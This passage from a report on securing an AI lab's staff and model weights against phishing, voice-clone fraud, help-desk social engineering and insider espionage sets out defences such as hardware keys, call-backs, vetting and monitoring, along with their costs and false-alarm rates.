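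### The same attack at Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, criminals texted staff at many technology companies links to copies of their employers' login pages. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys* reported that the criminals persuaded employees at Twilio, a communications company, that they had to change their passwords. The criminals then got into Twilio's systems.

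A very similar attack hit the internet company Cloudflare on 20 July (Cloudflare, 2022). The attackers registered a web address containing the company's name less than 40 minutes before sending the first text. At least 76 employees then received texts in under a minute, some on personal phones, and some of their relatives received them too. Cloudflare never found out where the attackers got the numbers.

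Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page, which passed them to the attackers at once. The page was also built to relay six-digit codes, which the attackers could have used before they expired. But Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application. Its logs show that the attackers entered correct passwords on the real login page but could not get past the hardware key check.

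The two companies may have differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with stopping the attack. But the failed logins are direct evidence that the key worked. Three of the 76 people gave away their passwords, a rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, which many security teams would be pleased with, an attacker who texts 76 people has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one password.

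Staff reports also helped. The first arrived within a minute, and the security team blocked the fake site on company devices two minutes later. The hosting company took the site down after 36 minutes. If the passwords had been enough to log in, the attackers could have accessed company systems long before then.

### Ways around the key

The easiest way around a security key may be to ask the company for a new one. An attacker phones the help desk, poses as an employee who has lost their key, and asks for a reset. If the help desk agrees, it registers the attacker's device to the employee's account, and the attacker then passes every check.

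In September 2023, attackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. The attack disrupted hotels and casinos for days. Rozema and Davis cite an estimate that it cost the company $100 million. Help desks are easy to exploit because their job is to get people working again quickly. Questions about a date of birth or a manager's name do not help much when a caller can look up the answers, and criminals or foreign actors have had some of that information for years.

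The lab can avoid most resets by giving everyone two keys, one of which they keep at home. If 5 per cent of staff lose a given key in a year, 250 people at the example lab will need a reset when everyone has one key. When everyone has two, about a dozen will, assuming the losses are independent. The 10,000 keys would cost $500,000 at an assumed $50 each. Someone who has lost both can come to an office with identity documents, or meet a colleague who knows them. For the 50 people who can reach the weights, two named security officers should reset logins together, with the employee in the room, and the help desk should have no power to do so.

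Attackers have several other options:

| Way around | Why the key does not stop it | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker login method | The fake page shows an error and requests a texted code instead | Turning off codes and every other fallback |
| Stolen session | The employee has already logged in | Short sessions that work on only one device, and a fresh touch of the key for sensitive actions |
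| Infected laptop | Malware acts through the employee's own login | Approved programs only, and a separate computer for work on weights |
| Personal account | The company does not control how the employee logs in | Free keys for personal accounts, and no company passwords or passkeys in them |
| Malicious app | The employee approves its access on the genuine site | Letting only administrators approve apps |

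When a site accepts a login, it gives the browser a token so that the employee does not have to log in again for every page. Malware that copies the token may let an attacker use the employee's logged-in session on another computer without a password or key. The fake page in the Cloudflare attack would also have started downloading a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Cloudflare says its laptops would have blocked the installation, but no employee got that far, so the attack did not test that defence.

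The most common oversight is leaving fallback login methods enabled, because a company that has bought security keys for everyone may think it has finished. If the login page still offers "try another way", the account is only as safe as the weakest option. Text-message recovery is especially weak, since a criminal can persuade or bribe phone company staff to move someone's number to a new SIM card.

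Personal accounts are harder for a lab to secure. An employee may have forwarded work documents to a private address or saved a company password in a home browser. The lab has no right to inspect these accounts, and staff would resent an attempt. It can offer security keys, help setting them up, and a support line that also covers family members.

### Cloned voices and faces

A security key can't verify who is on a phone or video call. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It described a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. But on a video call, the employee then saw and heard fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after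 checking with head office.

The employee had found the message suspicious, as training would recommend, but the fraudsters then used a video call to settle the doubt. Video used to be a reasonable way to check someone's identity, and many people still treat it as one.

People often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played 304 people pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. When the recordings came from two real people who sounded alike, they said yes about 11 per cent of the time. Another 300 people heard single recordings, knowing that some were artificial. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real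 voices.

Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds, and people did better with longer ones. An employee who knows the speaker well might also do better than these strangers. But the clones came from an inexpensive commercial service, and the listeners were not under pressure from an angry executive while they decided.

Other studies differ on how well people can recognise AI-generated voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners correctly classified only 37.5 per cent of recorded scam calls, worse than guessing, and were often confident when wrong. The test had just 22 listeners, and many mistook the real people reading the scripts for machines. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices,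 but that is still far from good enough for approving a payment or a password reset. Practice may not help much, as brief listening training in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* did not improve people's ability to tell deepfake voices from real ones.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged videos correctly 58 to 89 per cent of the time. Software that examines each frame has reached 80 to 90 per cent. Programs that look for physical signs, such as unnatural blinking or lip movements, range from 50 to 96 per cent and need high-quality video. These figures come from test collections, and detectors tend to do worse on fakes from newer tools. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection software works on recordings, not live calls.

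Fake calls are also rare, so detectors have the same base-rate problem as tests for spies. Suppose the example lab holds 10,000 video calls a week, one of which is fake, and the software is right 90 per cent of the time. The software would flag about 1,000 genuine calls a week and still have a one in ten chance of missing the fake. It could be useful as an extra check on the few calls that involve money or access, provided a clean result never replaces the other checks.

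### Call-backs and approvals that no caller can waive

A call-back lets staff check a request without having to judge whether a voice is real. The lab lists the requests that need one, such as payments, new access, login resets, changes to contact details, and sending unpublished research outside the company. An employee who receives such a request ends the conversation, finds the supposed requester's number in the company directory, calls it and repeats the request in full. The number must never come from the message or the caller. At Arup, a call to the finance chief's known number would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer.

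Confirmation through a second channel works only if the attacker does not control that channel too. An attacker with an employee's email login may be able to open the company chat with it, so a reply there does not prove that the employee sent it. The attacker may also have changed the employee's phone number in the directory. Staff should therefore not use a new number for call-backs until several days have passed and the employee has confirmed the change in person or from an old number.

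The call-back rule has to cover requests from the chief executive, because impostors often pose as senior staff. Senior staff should announce in advance that they will never ask anyone to skip a check, and they should thank people who call back to verify a request. Employees who have seen a colleague get into trouble for delaying an executive's request are unlikely to call back, even if the policy requires it.

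Enforcing the rule in software is safer still, and this can be done for access to the weights too. The payment system, the access system and the help desk's reset tool can block an action until a second named person has approved it with their own key. The second person must check the request independently, without joining the call that persuaded the first. No executive should be able to turn off the requirement, since an attacker could impersonate that executive.

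If staff at the example lab make 40 such requests every working day and each check takes five minutes, call-backs will take about 830 hours a year, less than half of one employee's time. The delays will annoy people out of proportion to the time they take. Requiring call-backs for only a short list of requests reduces the annoyance and makes staff less likely to invent shortcuts.

Call-backs do much less against elicitation. A researcher who explains a training method to a friendly consultant makes no payment and grants no access, so nothing triggers the check. The consultant may also have a working phone number and a website that match the false identity. The lab needs a clear rule about which subjects staff must not discuss with outsiders, whoever is asking.

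### When attempts rise a hundredfold

If each message has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for different defences, using effects from the trials where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

| Defence | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement alone | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
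| Training, with the effect found by Ho and colleagues | 0.9% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| Mandatory training, if it halves failures as Tóth and colleagues report | 0.5% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| Email warnings, with the effect found by Lain and colleagues | 0.34% | 29% | Nearly 100% |
| Call-backs that staff skip one time in 20 | 0.05% | 5% | 99% |
| Software that requires a second person, whom the attacker also deceives one time in 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
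| Hardware keys with no fallback, against fake login pages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A voluntary call-back is better than judgement alone, but someone will eventually skip it. With enforced approval by a second person, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts to get the same chance of success that 100 attempts give against one person's judgement. In practice, enforced approval should do better than the figures in the table, because nearly every failed attempt exposes a false request to a second person who may report it.

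Only the security key works equally well however many times an attacker tries, and it protects only against fake login pages. An attacker who cannot use those will try the help desk. If the help desk wrongly grants one fraudulent reset in a thousand, 100 calls have about a 10 per cent chance of success and 10,000 calls are almost certain to succeed. An attacker can make those calls cheaply with a cloned voice. Requiring people to appear in person for a reset, as new employees must, makes repeated attempts harder, because AI does little to reduce the cost of the journey or the risk of arrest.

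## Noticing an approach or a theft, and responding

An outsider's tip exposed Linwei Ding 19 months after he first uploaded Google's files. To find out sooner, a lab can check official records about its staff, look for odd activity on its systems and encourage people to report what they notice. All three methods produce far more false leads than real ones, so someone needs time to follow them up.

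### Continuous vetting

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. If someone got into debt or trouble with the police at a random point in that cycle and didn't report it, an average of about two and a half years would pass before the next reinvestigation.

Continuous vetting replaces these fixed reviews with automated searches that run for as long as a person holds a clearance. It is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of how the government checks its employees and contractors. The system searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports, foreign travel records and public records. When it finds something, an analyst at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks whether the record belongs to the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, an investigator may interview the person,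 and an adjudicator decides whether they keep the clearance. A service called Rap Back keeps people's fingerprints on file with the FBI and sends an alert if police later arrest them. In February, DCSA (2026) began extending Rap Back from a pilot group to contractors more widely.

The agency's director told Defense One (2025) that about four million clearance holders were enrolled. About 948,000 of those now enrolled work for private companies, according to ExecutiveGov. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job site for people with clearances, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people. At that rate, the example lab would get about 226 alerts a year if it could enrol everyone, and about two if it enrolled only the 50 people who can reach the weights. An alert may concern an arrest or an unpaid debt, so the rate does not measure how many spies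 the system has caught.

Following up alerts has been harder than producing them. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts, and that DCSA has struggled to reach some of the people concerned. The council expects to move national security staff to the full version of the system in the 2028 financial year. Delays to the IT system behind the reform have slowed progress, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

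Continuous vetting finds only what leaves a record. Most of the recent spies in Herbig's study received no payment, and a friendship with a fake consultant would not appear in court records. A lab also can't enrol staff who do no classified work. It can pay a background-check company to monitor court records, with each employee's written permission and within state law, but this is worth considering only for people with the most sensitive access.

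### The critical path

Records also reveal little about why someone turns against an employer. In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out a model of how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. It has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
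2. Stressors, such as a bad performance review, debt, illness or a death in the family.
3. Concerning behaviour that others can see, such as security violations, arguments or unreported travel.
4. A poor response from the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person abruptly.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. A study of 24 convicted American spies found that 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers also cite a finding that 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving a foreign government protected information. In a study of attacks on computer systems, 80 per cent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention through lateness, arguments or security violations.

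These figures describe people whom investigators caught, and researchers looked for the warning signs after they knew how each case ended. The figures also lack a comparison with loyal colleagues. If a third of the example lab's loyal staff have a bad review or a dispute in a given year, and five employees are hostile, about 1,665 loyal people and four or five hostile ones would share this warning sign. A quiet, well-liked employee who has decided to sell secrets might show no sign. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that very few employees show every element, and that good management can take people off the path.

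The model is therefore a poor way to score staff but a useful guide for managers, who control the fourth element. One company dismissed its chief information officer for reading executives' messages, and several years later he hacked into its systems. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage in a study of critical infrastructure. Sabotage differs from theft, but a lab can lower the risk of both by ending an employee's access during the dismissal meeting and treating the person decently.

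### Software that flags unusual behaviour

Monitoring software records logins, file openings, uploads and door badge use. It works out what is normal for each person and for others in the same job, then scores each person's day by how far it departs from that pattern. An engineer who usually opens about 40 files a day and then opens 200 would get a high score. Analysts choose the score that triggers an alert and, as with a polygraph, catching more culprits means accepting more false alarms.

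With 5,000 staff and one false alert per 1,000 person-days, the example lab would get five false alerts a day. The table assumes 250 working days a year and two hours to investigate each alert.

| Who is monitored | False alerts a day | False alerts a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who can reach weights | 0.05 | about 12 | 25 |
| 500 who see sensitive research | 0.5 | 125 | 250 |
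| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| All staff, plus ten AI agents each | 55 | 13,750 | 27,500 |

Handling the alerts for all staff would take little more than one full-time investigator, but including the agents would bring the total to about 14. Monitoring everyone also reduces trust. At this alert rate, an innocent employee has a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alert in a year, so the lab would investigate about 1,100 innocent people annually.

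Nobody can say how many real thieves such software would catch at an AI lab. No frontier lab appears to have published detection and false alarm rates for its own staff, and companies rarely share logs of real insiders. Researchers therefore often use synthetic data from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which simulates office workers and a few malicious insiders. Detectors built on neural networks, and more recently on language models, often score above 90 per cent on this data.

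One widely used version of the data has 70 malicious employees among 1,000, which is 70 times the rate assumed at the example lab. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of culprits and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Culprits would make up 59 per cent of the people it flags in the synthetic data, but only about 2 per cent at the example lab. A later version has a more realistic five culprits among 4,000 employees, but with so few, missing one lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Simulated staff also behave more regularly than researchers with a deadline, and a detector may learn patterns peculiar to the simulation instead of the behaviour of real thieves.

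Cases at Coinbase and Google suggest that alerts often come late. In both, monitoring flagged insiders only after they had taken data. A patient thief can also copy a few pages a day until the monitoring software treats the copying as normal.

Narrow rules cause fewer false alarms than a general search for odd behaviour. One such rule could flag a badge swiped in California while its owner's laptop is in China, which rarely has an innocent explanation. A lab can also plant decoys, such as a fake training recipe in a folder that nobody's work requires, and investigate whenever someone opens one. Search tools and AI agents may open decoys by accident, so the lab has to exclude those. Language models can gather the records behind an alert and draft a summary. An investigator should still check the original records before questioning anyone, because a plausible but wrong summary could seriously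 harm an employee.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Co-workers sometimes know things that software can't detect. In 31 per cent of the insider attacks on financial companies that Shaw and Sellers cite, someone other than the attacker had specific information about the plan. In about two-thirds of those cases that person was a co-worker, which means a co-worker knew of the plan in about one attack in five.

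In the early 2000s, PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre for research on personnel security, studied why people don't report concerns about colleagues. It found that staff were willing to report something plainly connected to security, such as a colleague giving secret papers to an outsider. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts or marriage trouble, which they saw as private. Shaw and Sellers add that some co-workers don't report because they fear damaging the person's career, expect retribution or believe management favours the person.

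A lab should keep two separate lists. The list of things staff must report should be short and limited to clear security matters, such as copying research to a personal account, asking for a colleague's login or hiding a paid outside job. The list for personal troubles should tell staff where a colleague can get help, without requiring them to report anyone.

### Contact reports that carry no penalty

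A contact report is an employee's short account of an approach by an outsider. It only has to cover who made contact, how, what they asked for, what they offered and what the employee told them. The report should take a few minutes to write and go to a small security team, not to the employee's manager or human resources.

Employees will hold back from reporting if they expect to lose their project or their access as a result. The lab can promise in writing that it will not punish anyone for being approached, for replying, or for an honest mistake that they report promptly. It can't promise immunity to someone who has deliberately sold research, and it should say so. If a report requires a temporary change in access, the employee should keep their pay and their place on the team.

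One report can protect everyone else the attacker has approached, as with a phishing email. Someone should answer each report within a day, even if only to say that the recruiter was genuine, because people in the phishing trials reported more after hearing that they were right.

### Finding a hostile approach among ordinary recruiters

AI staff receive so many job offers that a rule to report all of them would fail within a week. If each of the 500 people who see sensitive research gets five messages a week, they receive 130,000 a year. Reporting every one, at two minutes each, would take over 4,300 hours. The lab should instead ask for reports on a few signs:

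| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Offers money for a short report on AI trends | Genuine research firms pay for expert advice | Ask who the client is, and check with the firm |
| Wants to move to an encrypted app at once | Many recruiters prefer messaging apps | Stay on the original site until the lab has checked |
| Asks about current work before describing the job | A clumsy technical interview | Decline, and note whether they keep asking |
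| Knows an internal codename or who is on a team | A former colleague told them | Report it the same day |
| Offers a free trip to a conference or interview abroad | Conferences often pay speakers' travel | Contact the organiser independently |

The lab can make the first sign much clearer by banning paid consulting on AI without prior approval. Employees then have to check with the lab about any offer to pay for a report, and they have an easy excuse for declining.

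Comparing similar messages can reveal a campaign even when each message looks ordinary by itself. Staff could forward doubtful messages to an address where software groups them by sender, website, phone number, payment details and the subject of the questions. Suppose one false recruiter writes to 20 staff, and each has a 10 per cent chance of forwarding the message. The lab has an 88 per cent chance of receiving at least one copy and a 61 per cent chance of receiving the two or more it needs to see a pattern. An attacker can use AI to give each target a different recruiter with a different style. Investigators can then look for repeated questions, because an attacker who wants a particular training method has to keep asking about it. They can also compare reports with other labs.

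### Help for people under pressure

Some employees who report an approach need help as well as a reply. Someone other than the investigators has to provide that help, or people with the most to hide will avoid it. Before the employee explains the problem, the person helping should say what they can keep confidential and what they have to pass on, such as a danger to life or a theft in progress.

Debt is the easiest of these problems for a lab to solve. The lab can offer a confidential financial adviser and emergency loans that do not go through the employee's manager. If 2 per cent of the 500 people who see sensitive research borrow an average of $20,000 each year, the lab lends $200,000 a year, and employees will probably repay most of it.

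A blackmailer relies on the victim's fear of being found out. The lab can reduce that fear by promising not to discipline anyone for an affair, a private debt or an embarrassing photograph. Staff should save the messages, stop replying and call the support contact before paying or handing over anything. The lab should also tell them that it will not assume an intimate picture or recording is real, because AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. The blackmailer will tell someone who has already passed on a small document that it is too late to come forward, so the lab should make clear that doing so now will count in their favour.

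Threats to relatives abroad are harder to deal with, because no company can protect them from their own government. The lab can pay for a lawyer, contact the FBI with the employee's agreement, and help relatives with visas or relocation if they want to leave. It can also temporarily remove the employee's sensitive access while keeping them on full pay, so they can truthfully tell whoever is making the threats that they no longer have that access. If opening the weights always takes two people, every employee can truthfully say that they can't do it alone.

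An employee who thinks someone is following them should go to a police station or a busy public place, call 911, as the Palantir employee did, and note the car's license plate if they can do so safely. They should not drive home or confront the person. The lab should staff a phone line day and night and keep camera footage from around its offices for several months.

Staff travelling abroad can take a laptop and phone that hold no research and cannot reach the weights. A short conversation before the trip should cover device searches at borders, unusually generous hosts and whom to call if officials detain them. A second conversation after the trip gives them an easy chance to mention anything odd. If each of the 500 makes two foreign trips a year and the two conversations take half an hour per trip, the lab spends 500 hours a year on them.

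The lab can offer partners and parents security keys, removal of their addresses from data brokers, and advice on home locks and cameras. It should also give them the emergency number, since a partner may be the first to notice a stranger outside or an employee's sudden secret friendship. Families should be free to refuse all of it.

### What to do when a report or alert looks real

If anyone may be in danger, the lab calls the police first. Otherwise it starts by preserving evidence, because someone who notices that they have lost access may begin deleting files. Investigators copy the relevant logs, emails, badge records and camera footage, image the work laptop if they can do so unnoticed, and record who handles each copy. Only a few people should know about the investigation at this stage. Two years is a safer minimum for keeping logs than 12 months. A lab that kept them for only 12 months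 would have lost the records of Ding's first three rounds of uploads by the time the tip arrived.

The lab then decides whether to cut access openly, which is faster, or quietly, which gives investigators time to learn who else is involved.

| Situation | What the lab cuts | When the employee learns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is copying weights now | All accounts, open sessions and the laptop, together | At once |
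| An outsider has an innocent employee's login | All open sessions, followed by a new login in person | At once, by a call to a known number |
| A suspicion, with no copying under way | Weights and sensitive research, as part of a wider access review | At the interview |
| A threatened employee has asked for help | Whatever the employee and the lab agree on | The employee already knows |

An investigator may want to leave a suspect's access open and watch what they do. The lab should refuse if the suspect can reach the weights, since copying them may take only a few hours. It should also lock the suspect's accounts and devices at the same time, which Google did not do with Ding.

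The lab then calls the authorities. FBI field offices have coordinators for private companies, and a lab should meet its local one before it needs help. The company's lawyers should be involved early, because a clumsy search can spoil evidence or break privacy law. Agents may ask the lab to delay the interview. If it goes ahead, two calm people should search the older logs first and then ask open questions. Google questioned Ding before anyone had searched them.

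Protecting staff includes protecting a suspected employee, who may be innocent, frightened or under threat. The lab should keep paying the employee until it reaches a decision, and provide one named contact and access to a counsellor. It should also keep the name of whoever reported the problem confidential and watch for retaliation against that person.

Staff who could be the next targets need a warning the same day, with the name, pretext and phone number the false recruiter used. Other employees can wait for a short factual message once investigators agree it will do no harm. The message should not name a suspect who has not been charged, or mention anyone's nationality. If the lab says nothing, colleagues will probably guess who the suspect is and where they come from.

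### What help the government gives

A company can't arrest a foreign agent, and it rarely knows whether a false recruiter who wrote to its staff has also approached other firms. The government may know, but former officials doubt that it is giving AI companies enough attention. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster said that work against foreign spying had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had taken resources since 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that recent executive orders gave the FBI and intelligence agencies specific tasks to protect quantum research. AI has no equivalent framework, although the White House has told national security agencies to help protect it. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) argued that changing priorities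 at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were weakening US counterintelligence.

The agencies received the instruction in a June presidential memo covering frontier models and the data centres that run them, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The FBI warns companies about fake recruiters and false applicants, and military investigators say they help companies guard against spies. Some executives call this help one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Agencies have reasons to hold back, since a detailed warning can expose its source. But a lab that reports 50 approaches and never learns which were hostile can't improve its filters, and its staff may stop reporting them.

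David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described a fuller exchange in separate testimony to the same committee. Under his plan, set out in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, the government would give frontier labs classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and rapid coordination during incidents. The labs would have to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response. He also wants young companies to have designated contacts, so that a founder who gets a suspicious approach knows whom to call. A yes-or-no answer about a particular recruiter would be a good start, because it would help the lab while revealing little about how the agency knew.

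The executive order of September 2026 provides none of this and places no duty on labs to vet or protect their staff. It tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The White House announced it alongside an accord with the industry, and the vice-president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

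An earlier order, from June, set up voluntary government testing of new models and ruled out using it to create mandatory licences, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The unpublished framework behind the tests reportedly comes closer to a rule about staff. During a 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). That would protect a new model for a month but would not help an employee facing threats.

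Labs are also hiring their own security experts from government. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, and that a former FBI agent has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. These hires know how foreign intelligence services work and whom to contact in the US government. They may also bring habits from agencies where employees accept far more intrusion than researchers would.

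### Limits on monitoring

US employers can monitor work accounts and devices fairly freely, with some limits. Federal labour law protects most employees who discuss pay or conditions with each other, so a lab must not use its security tools to track their organising. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring. California gives employees a right to know what personal data a large employer collects, and it generally bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts. In many European countries, a lab would need a stronger justification for monitoring and might have to consult staff representatives first.

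A further problem is that the critical-path model counts psychiatric illness as a predisposition. Federal disability law restricts employers' questions about health, and a lab that treated therapy as a warning sign would discourage people from getting it. Managers should respond to conduct, such as repeated security violations, and not try to diagnose employees.

Monitoring can also turn into suspicion of one group. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some speakers at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures. A lab can check for bias by comparing how often it investigates staff from different backgrounds and how often those investigations find wrongdoing. If it investigates Chinese-born engineers three times as often as other engineers but finds no more wrongdoing per case, its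 analysts are probably treating origin as evidence.

Whistleblowers are especially hard for software to distinguish from thieves, because someone documenting a safety problem may also open files outside their usual work, save copies and contact people outside the company. Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain frontier AI staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

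The security team should have no access to that channel or its records. If an alert appears to involve a protected disclosure, an outside lawyer should review it before anyone at the company learns the employee's name. The lawyer can still let the lab stop a transfer of weights, because nobody needs to transfer weights to report a danger.

The people who run the monitoring can read almost everything about their colleagues, so they belong on the list of access holders too. Opening someone's records should require a written reason and a second person's approval, and someone outside the team should review these requests every few months. When the lab clears someone, it should delete that person's file. It should also tell staff each year how many alerts it investigated, how many proved serious and how many people it helped.
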